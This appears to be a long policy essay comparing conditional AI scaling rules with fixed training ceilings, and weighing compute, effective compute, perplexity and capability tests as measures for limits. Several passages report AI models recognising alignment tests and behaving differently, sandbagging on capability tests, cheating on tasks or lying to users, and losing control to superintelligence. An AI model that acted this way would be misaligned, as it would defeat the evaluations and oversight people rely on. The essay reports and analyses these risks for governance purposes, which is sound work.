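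Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's judgement twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, which provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

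Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the team, thinks a threshold that Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed as well. A conditional rule is of little use in such a dispute if the company it binds also decides what counts as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic can fairly reply that the public knows about these disagreements because the company gave METR access. Embedded evaluators should make such checks routine. Amodei promised in September that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company would remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

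METR's November report shows how broad that exception is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also pointed out that METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its scaling policy. His reason is plausible, but it would apply equally to the evaluators' reports. Mowshowitz writes that developers are already giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

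The 14-day rule is even harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software engineer at Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. Better tools for finding faults in code, for example, could improve both a model's security and its successor's programming. The engineer also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date for the delayed run. He still believes that something was postponed, because the delay appeared in the company's share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

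### Promises that change

Critics can also point out that companies rewrite these policies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight months before METR reported that its pace had doubled. If Cotra is right about the threshold, the old promise might have required the company to stop training this autumn unless it could show matching safeguards. OpenAI narrowed its policy in April 2025, when it stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company planned to address those risks in other ways.

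Neither case proves that a company removed a limit because a particular model was about to reach it. Some revision is also sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like, and all twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates. But nobody outside the company has to consent to a weaker rule, so a developer can drop a safeguard it has found to be expensive by the same procedure it would use to drop a useless one.

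Amodei's supporters would say that this is why he wants a law. A company that keeps a strict promise while its rivals ignore theirs may lose its lead without making anyone safer, so companies tend to break voluntary promises when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. Others doubt that he wants to slow down. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue "full speed ahead". A binding law would make Amodei's motives matter much less, because it would hold Anthropic to the same limits as everyone else.

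### What tests can miss

A conditional rule is only as reliable as the tests that trigger it. Mowshowitz argued in his article on the Preparedness Framework that no team of testers can draw out a model's abilities as fully as internet users will after its release. A developer should therefore set each threshold well below the level of ability it fears. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit to testing for a model's full abilities, so several developers may be underestimating their models by default.

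Models are also becoming harder to test as they improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models. METR's *Notes* also describe a November study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

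This weakens the evidence that models are well behaved, because a model that recognises an alignment test could behave well there and differently elsewhere. It does not show that models hide abilities. The problem would affect safety cases more than thresholds, since safety cases need positive evidence of good behaviour.

Developers can compensate with safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned, such as locked-down computers, separate monitoring software and people who approve risky actions. They can also test in settings copied from real use, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests. These measures give developers more time while models are too weak to get past the safeguards.

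Beyond that point, a developer that applied the rule honestly might no longer be able to show that its safeguards were adequate. It would then have to stop scaling without knowing when it could start again.

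## The case for a fixed ceiling on training

Supporters of a fixed ceiling want to settle the stopping point before any developer reaches it. They would forbid training beyond a set level until scientists agree that going further is safe and the public consents to it. The ceiling would apply even to a developer whose safeguards were good enough to continue under a conditional rule, and someone other than the developer would decide when to lift it.

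OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes close to a fixed ceiling. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. But the proposed limits could rise without a scientific consensus.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known early call for a ceiling is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 31,000 people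 have signed.

The letter did not define its limit numerically. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would put it at about 2e25 FLOP, but "more powerful" could also refer to what a model can do. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter also left open how anyone would verify the pause. Developers could keep improving existing models, and the signatories wanted them to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. Those protocols were supposed to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody had the job of certifying them before training resumed. Strictly speaking, the letter proposed a pause of at least six months, not yet a ceiling on training.

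Asking AI companies to observe a fixed ceiling failed. By July 2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 with an estimated 25 times GPT-4's compute. Campaigners had meanwhile begun drafting treaties, including Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements and an earlier proposal for an AI treaty.

### Aguirre's two caps

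Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) that governments limit the total compute behind any model's output to 1e27 FLOP and the rate at which an AI system runs to 1e20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 1e25 FLOP or 1e18 FLOP/s.

The second cap is meant to keep systems from operating too fast for people to control. It is loose, allowing about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, which is enough for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token to produce roughly 50 million tokens a second.

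The training cap was above the compute used to train any model at the time, so it would not have restricted developers at first. It probably would now, or will soon. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 4, they reached 1e27 FLOP around the start of 2026, though one forecaster didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

Aguirre wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he accepts that weaker systems could still do serious damage. He also proposes licences and strict liability for these systems, with the heaviest burden on those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence.

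Governments could adjust his numbers as they learn more. He thinks the United States and China must each decide not to build superintelligence and then make an agreement with other countries. He would reconsider only with "deep scientific understanding" of AI and after a discussion that included people all over the world.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

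The first signatories listed in the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The institute's web pages give two different totals for later signatures, 71,390 and 134,015.

People with so little else in common could sign because the text leaves almost everything open. A government that adopted it would have to decide how many researchers make a consensus, and whether a poll, an election or a referendum shows that the public agrees. The hardest choice would be which training runs count as developing superintelligence, since developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

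### The draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, tried to turn the statement into law a month later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules for training:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
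| Up to 1e22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Over 1e24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 1e23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new model at the limit would be about the size of the 91-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked budget. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

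Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to reach 1e24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more capable general models. If a project ignored the ban, they envisage sanctions and, if those failed, stronger action to disrupt it.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit other members. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council agreed to keep it.

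The ban might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They do not include public consent, the statement's second condition.

### Why stop before anyone has built it

Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, developers can't find a bad goal in the code and delete it, and researchers can't say with confidence how a model will act in unfamiliar situations. They add that developers have failed to solve easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models cheat on their tasks or lie to users.

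Aguirre argues that even a well-meaning superintelligence would be beyond control. He asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster, and compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern would have no idea what was going on. He says his conclusion approaches a mathematical fact, which is too strong. He grants in a footnote that the formal results behind it are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics.

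If people lost control to such a system, they might never get it back. Regulators can revise the rules for aircraft and medicines after an accident, but they could not do so after human extinction. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10 per cent figure is a matter of opinion, however. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of responding AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or higher, so most put it lower.

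Supporters of a fixed ceiling argue that testing a finished model comes too late. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during testing. Once a dangerous model exists, thieves can copy it, and its owner will want to earn back what it cost. Governments would also have to control every computer able to run it, while before training they need to watch only the sites large enough for the training run.

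Developers can reduce the problem by testing copies of the model saved during a training run. The draft treaty lets officials demand these copies and order a pause if they find worrying abilities. Testing helps only if it catches the ability and the ability appears gradually enough for someone to stop the run in time.

### Why choose a number

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while a developer can calculate in advance how many FLOP the training will use.

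A numerical limit is also harder to argue about than a judgment of danger. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and they didn't need to agree on whether a particular bomb was dangerous. A developer and a rival government could argue for months over whether a model "substantially" helps someone make a weapon. A fixed limit also gives companies less opportunity to reinterpret a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

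Approving larger models case by case is safe only if every approval is right. Suppose each approval has a 2 per cent chance of missing a fatal danger. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18 per cent, after ten approvals and 45 per cent after thirty. A ceiling avoids this growing risk as long as it is set below the level at which models become dangerous.

The main weakness of the case for a fixed ceiling is that nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Aguirre's cap and the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty came out eight months apart and differ by a factor of a thousand. Part of the difference is because Scher and colleagues want to stop well before AI can automate AI research, but both caps are still based on guesses about where the danger starts.

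*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. If a filter catches too many models, developers run some unnecessary tests, but a ceiling set at the wrong level could block harmless models for decades or fail to prevent the disaster it was meant to stop.

### Idle chips and a sudden jump

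A ban on large training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips. When the ban ends, developers could use the accumulated chips all at once and skip the intermediate models that would have shown them what was coming. Bostrom raises a version of this objection, known as compute overhang. If the largest possible run kept growing fourfold a year during the ban, it would be twice as large after six months, 64 times as large after three years and about a thousand times as large after five.

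A government or treaty body could avoid the jump by raising the ceiling in steps. It might allow runs four times as large, let researchers study the resulting models for a year, and then decide whether to raise the ceiling again. The stock of chips would probably also grow more slowly, because companies that can't train bigger models have less reason to buy chips, though they would still buy many to serve their users.

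Raising the limit in steps does not help if the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues worry about "breakout", in which a country tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 30 per cent of their top speed could perform 1e24 FLOP in just over nine hours and match Grok 4's training compute in a little over six months.

The treaty proposal discusses dismantling the chips and factories, which might force anyone who broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. It instead leaves them in place so that people can keep using existing AI, and relies on inspectors to notice a violation and governments to act on it. The overhang is therefore a reasonable objection to the treaty, but a much weaker one to a short pause like the one requested in 2023.

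### Better methods and the ban on research

As training methods improve, a fixed limit on compute would allow more capable systems. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Aguirre says governments may have to keep lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues would try to stop methods from improving, so their proposed treaty restricts research.

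They think such restrictions on research are normally a bad idea, but see no alternative because a limit on compute alone would leave developers free to improve their methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview these people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

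The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. An idea for a better training method can be kept in a notebook, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre with its building and power supply. The ban would also be hard to keep narrow, because research that makes models cheaper to run may make them more capable too.

### Who would hold the power

Enforcement would give governments a lot of control over computing. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could examine training code and data, police could search for hidden chips, and intelligence agencies could watch researchers. Two governments would have a veto over the limits for every member. Aguirre admits that, within a country, his own plan would look a lot like nationalising computation.

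Aguirre answers that he would rather see governments control computing power than take over the most powerful AI software. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict publication of nuclear research. They suggest narrow powers and shared control to prevent abuse.

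The comparison is persuasive if someone is close to building a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If that is decades away, people would live under the inspections for a long time to guard against a distant danger. Even people who think it is close have a reason to ask for more than two governments on the council.

### Lost benefits and narrow systems

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some useful abilities. The loss can be large when a ban lasts for decades. Suppose that each year's delay loses 1 per cent of the value at stake, as in the earlier table, and that the risk is 10 per cent. Even a ban that removed all the risk would stop being worthwhile after about ten and a half years. A 20-year ban would lose 18 per cent of the value, so it would make sense only to someone who thought the risk was above 18 per cent.

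Many supporters of a ceiling would reject the 1 per cent figure because it is far too high for anyone who also counts future generations. The loss would also be smaller if people kept benefiting from existing models and new specialised ones.

Aguirre wants to keep what he calls "Tool AI", meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties he considers dangerous. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any person but does nothing else. He also includes general systems that answer questions without acting on their own. He thinks Tool AI could bring most of the advances in medicine and science that people hope for.

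A FLOP limit applies to medical models as well as chatbots, so the draft treaty allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other uses, even above 1e24 FLOP. The head of the technical body decides which uses are safe, again subject to a veto. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should be narrowed to exclude things like spellcheckers.

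These exemptions bring back some of the case-by-case judgement that a fixed ceiling was supposed to avoid. Officials would have to decide whether a large medical model was narrow, and developers would have an incentive to describe their models as narrow. Aguirre warns that strengthening one of his three properties tends to strengthen the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous agent.

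### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable. Scher and colleagues partly agree about feasibility, since they say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They think it could develop if leaders understood the risk, and they propose starting with small steps such as exchanging information, as earlier arms-control agreements did. They are more confident about technical feasibility, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make.

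Proponents of a fixed ceiling on training made their case in November 2025 and warned that delay would weaken it. Since then, Trump has refused to slow AI development, and METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Public pressure for a treaty is still modest. In November 2026, about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand an agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. The organisers announced rallies in about twenty cities.

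Ceiling advocates disagree with Amodei more sharply about whether a stop is desirable. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues reply that even five years might not be enough. They also doubt that AI can do the work quickly, because people would first have to align that AI or find a way to get honest work from it while it is unaligned.

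Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause was that models were still too weak to be worth studying. That objection doesn't apply to the draft treaty, because researchers could keep working on today's models. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models. Researchers could then spend decades building the record of solved problems needed to lift the ceiling, without ever working on the problems that matter most above it.

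## What a limit could be measured in

Every proposal to slow or stop training depends on a measurable quantity. The draft treaty uses FLOP, OpenAI prefers perplexity, and Amodei wants the law to refer to levels of capability. Ideally, a developer could know the measure's value before training, outsiders could compare it between companies, nobody could easily game it, and it would rise and fall with the harm people fear.

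### Training compute

Governments trying to identify the most powerful models have usually measured training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and a US executive order that Trump later revoked set one of 1e26. Heim and Koessler defend the choice mainly on practical grounds. Developers already estimate the compute for a large run in advance, because the chips cost millions of dollars. A cloud company that rents out those chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold, with the same methods, also ends up with a weaker model. It could more easily lower its score on a particular benchmark while keeping most of the model's abilities.

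Compute also correlates with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats this as one of the main advantages of measuring compute.

The connection with harm is much weaker. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Suppose the three correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4, and compute would explain only about 16 per cent of the variation in risk. The rest would come from things like how many people want to misuse a model and how well hospitals and power companies can withstand an attack.

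In 2024 Sara Hooker, a critic of scaling, questioned whether compute indicates risk at all and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Her examples of small new models beating large old ones are good evidence against a fixed threshold, because a law written in FLOP treats a 2022 model and a 2026 model the same if they were trained with the same amount of compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands what a threshold is for. They want to use it as a filter to identify which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards are necessary. The EU already does something similar with online platforms, which must assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and less final the requirements attached to it should be. This is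 a good defense of using FLOP as a filter, but it counts against using FLOP alone to set a ceiling.

### How better methods erode a cap

If training methods improve threefold a year, then after three years a cap of 1e26 FLOP will allow models that would have taken 27 times as much compute (3<sup>3</sup>) when the cap was set. If they improve sixfold a year, the multiple is 216. The table also shows how far a government would have to lower the cap over those three years to keep the permitted level of ability constant.

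| Yearly improvement in methods | What 1e26 FLOP is worth after three years | Cap needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 1.6e27 | 6.3e24 |
| 3-fold | 2.7e27 | 3.7e24 |
| 6-fold | 2.2e28 | 4.6e23 |

At the threefold rate, a developer under the cap could match Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOP to train, with methods only 18 months newer. The sixfold rate is hypothetical, but threefold may already be too low, because the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in compute.

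A government that kept lowering its cap would also have to supervise many more developers. The 4.6e23 FLOP in the last row is less than Meta used to train the smallest Llama 3 model in 2024. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, a 4.6e23 FLOP run costs roughly $320,000, which a university department or a well-funded start-up could pay.

They expected this kind of change to happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They also give reasons to raise a threshold, for example if tests show that the models above it are harmless. That flexibility suits a threshold used as a filter, but a ceiling that officials can raise whenever they are reassured is much closer to a conditional rule.

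Even a compute cap that nobody updates would considerably slow the growth of effective compute. If compute grew fourfold and the efficiency of training methods threefold each year, effective compute would grow about 1,700-fold in three years without a cap and 27-fold with one.

### What a FLOP count misses

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. A developer at a cap of 1e26 FLOP could then add unlimited reinforcement learning (RL). If its RL used half as much compute as pretraining, as in the larger of the earlier worked examples, 5e25 FLOP would go uncounted. Counting RL compute would solve only part of the problem, because a FLOP of RL may add more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. At the top of the range that Heim and Koessler cite, techniques applied after pretraining would improve a model as much as a twentyfold increase in compute, so a model at the cap would perform like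 one trained with 2e27 FLOP.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, is harder to count. Suppose a developer has a 2-trillion-parameter model that took 5e26 FLOP to train, and has it write 2 trillion tokens of worked answers. Writing the answers takes about 8e24 FLOP, and training a 13-billion-parameter model on them takes 1.6e23. Under the EU's rule, which includes compute used to generate training data, the small model's total is just over 8e24, below the 1e25 threshold. Neither the training figure nor the EU total includes the 5e26 FLOP used to train the large model. A worldwide cap would prevent anyone from training a stronger model to distil from, but developers could still use existing ones.

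A limit on training compute also doesn't cover the compute used to run the system. If a developer can trade training against inference one for one, as some researchers assume, it can match a model trained with ten times its permitted compute by using ten times as much compute on each answer. That would cost too much for a free chatbot, but a company that wants one very good answer could afford it, as could an attacker looking for one flaw in a bank's software. Aguirre's separate cap on how fast a system runs is partly meant to address this, though a patient user could let the system run for longer.

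### Effective compute

A cap on effective compute would account for better methods. Researchers train small models with an old method and a new one, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the new method needs a third as much, a 1e26 FLOP run using the new method counts as 3e26 FLOP.

The multiplier is uncertain. Published estimates of progress range from about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, which compounds to 16-fold or 43-fold over three years. Two competent analysts could therefore put the same run at 1.6e27 or 4.3e27. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones, in which case the small experiments would understate the multiplier.

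Each developer has its own methods, so a regulator would need a separate multiplier for every company. To check each multiplier, the regulator would need access to closely guarded training techniques. Otherwise, the developer would run the comparison itself, and would want the answer to be low. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure.

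### Pachocki's proposal

A limit on loss would use the result of the small-model experiments without converting it into compute. Jakub Pachocki proposed this on 22 November 2026 in the essay in which OpenAI published its loss figures. He asks developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and on a concrete advance in people's ability to understand and monitor AI that must be achieved before anyone exceeds it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Later limits would work the same way.

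He also wants developers to share standards for testing such models and for publishing information about them. Before anyone uses a model, outside critics or internal teams would try to find flaws in its safety case. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and technology, notes that he did not name a first limit or a date. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

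Pachocki mainly argues that new abilities come from better prediction, so loss remains informative after benchmarks stop being useful. He is especially worried about AI doing research on pretraining methods. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results soon after reaching a certain loss, and he thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

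Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the loss is in natural logarithms. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. OpenAI's figures then convert as follows:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
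| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

In the next window, the model would on average be about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. OpenAI could get there soon, since it already has a model at about 0.76. At the rate of decline that METR fitted to OpenAI's recent models, the loss would reach 0.70 in about five months. At the slower rate of 2022 to early 2026, it would take nearly three years. Developers who want to set the first limit before anyone crosses it may have only a few months to agree.

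A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute cap because better pretraining methods don't weaken it. A developer with a better method reaches the same limit with less compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Engineers can also forecast loss from smaller runs and watch it during the large one, so they could stop at the limit without waiting for a finished model.

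### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

OpenAI's essay lists four problems with perplexity. Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

Scores are hard to compare partly because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens, its average loss is 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 325, its average is 0.62, and it appears to have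 passed Pachocki's next window.

Dividing by characters instead would give both models 0.2. But the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes that the text, its formatting and the amount of context given to the model must match too. OpenAI is unlikely to share its test set of company code with competitors, who could train on it if it did. An outside body could keep a secret test set and run every model on it, but would need the probabilities that each model assigns to the text. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a guide to the British government's AI testing software, lists only two services that supply these probabilities. Developers of closed models would have to give testers special access.

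Average loss is also detached from real tasks, which is a harder problem to fix. It mixes a few tokens that decide whether an answer is right with many that are easy to predict. For example, suppose two models are scored on the same 100-token solution to a sum. One gives 99 per cent probability to each routine token but only 5 per cent to the correct final number. The other gives 96 per cent to every token. Both have an average loss of about 0.04, although the first will nearly always get the sum wrong.

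A limit on pretraining loss can miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little better than GPT-4's, although it came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed almost all the progress that RL and reasoning brought in that time.

It is hard to say how large a step in loss is without knowing the floor, the lowest possible loss. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes over a third of the remaining loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.30. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponent, which comes from different text, the step would take about 14 times as much compute in the first case and about twice as much in the second. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If that is right, limits spaced at equal steps in loss would allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

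### How rivals and critics replied

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he thinks that using loss as a limit has drawbacks, which a complete system of pacing would have to address. He stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a company could move closer to such self-improvement through RL while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

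Other rivals were less enthusiastic. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic, now a listed company, and the developers of freely downloadable models would accept a shared cap.

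Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses "at least half the picture" and is hard to compare across companies, but still considers it highly useful. He wants every leading developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders can at first only track each company's progress over time. That seems sensible, because a sudden fall in perplexity within one family of models would be a warning even if nobody could compare it with another company's scores.

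The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits to using little test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, the change would have raised the loss per token and made progress in those years look slower than it was.

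Loss would become easier to game once a limit depended on it. Researchers now work hard to lower loss, so a published score is probably close to the best they can do, but under a cap they would prefer a high loss. A developer could train a model on less code, so that it did badly on a test made of code but became very good at biology. The developer could also measure the loss before the final part of training, when a lower learning rate usually brings a further improvement, and call the rest fine-tuning. An outside body could prevent some of this by testing the model on several kinds of text after all training except RL.

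Even with an honest score, a regulator would not know where to set the limit. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki admits that the abilities in the next window are unpredictable too. He can reasonably answer that this is a reason to stop before the next jump, but it also means that a limit of 0.70 could be too late or unnecessarily early.

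### Testing what models can do

Capability tests measure something much closer to harm. If people fear that a model will help someone break into a power company, testers can build a copy of the company's network and see whether the model gets in. Such a result can justify a costly restriction better than a FLOP count can.

However, nobody can run the test before training starts. A developer can test copies saved during the run, but by then it has spent much of the budget and may already be using an early version for its own research.

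Tests stop being informative when the best models pass nearly everything, as they now do on FrontierMath's hardest problems. A limit written as a score on one test would have to be replaced regularly, and each time people would have to argue over which score on the new test matches the old one. Combined scales such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index make this easier. But at the recent pace, models would reach a limit set three points above the best public model on that index in two or three months.

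Weak elicitation, or failing to bring out everything a model can do, makes scores too low. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in on 5 per cent of attempts. Someone who tests it once on each target will report 5 per cent, but an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Heim and Koessler therefore say testers should fine-tune a model and use other enhancements before deciding what it can't do. A developer that wants to stay under a limit has an incentive to test less thoroughly, and can lower the score by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools.

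Models that recognise tests might also deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI expects both test awareness and the decline of current alignment audits to continue as loss falls. If so, capability tests will become least reliable roughly when a limit matters most. They could still show that a model has a dangerous ability, since a successful break-in is hard to fake, but a failed attempt would prove much less.

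### AI's share of AI research

People who worry mainly about recursive self-improvement might limit how much of the research AI does. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic and other companies already use AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write programs that filter training data. Amodei calls recursive self-improvement "full" when each model builds the next without people taking part in or understanding the process. Meta's Alexandr Wang finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of fully unconstrained self-improvement, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*.

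Limiting the percentage of research work that AI does would be risky, because an error of a few points changes the speed of research far more near the top of the range than in the middle. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 50 per cent doubles the speed, 80 per cent makes it five times as fast, and 95 per cent makes it twenty times as fast.

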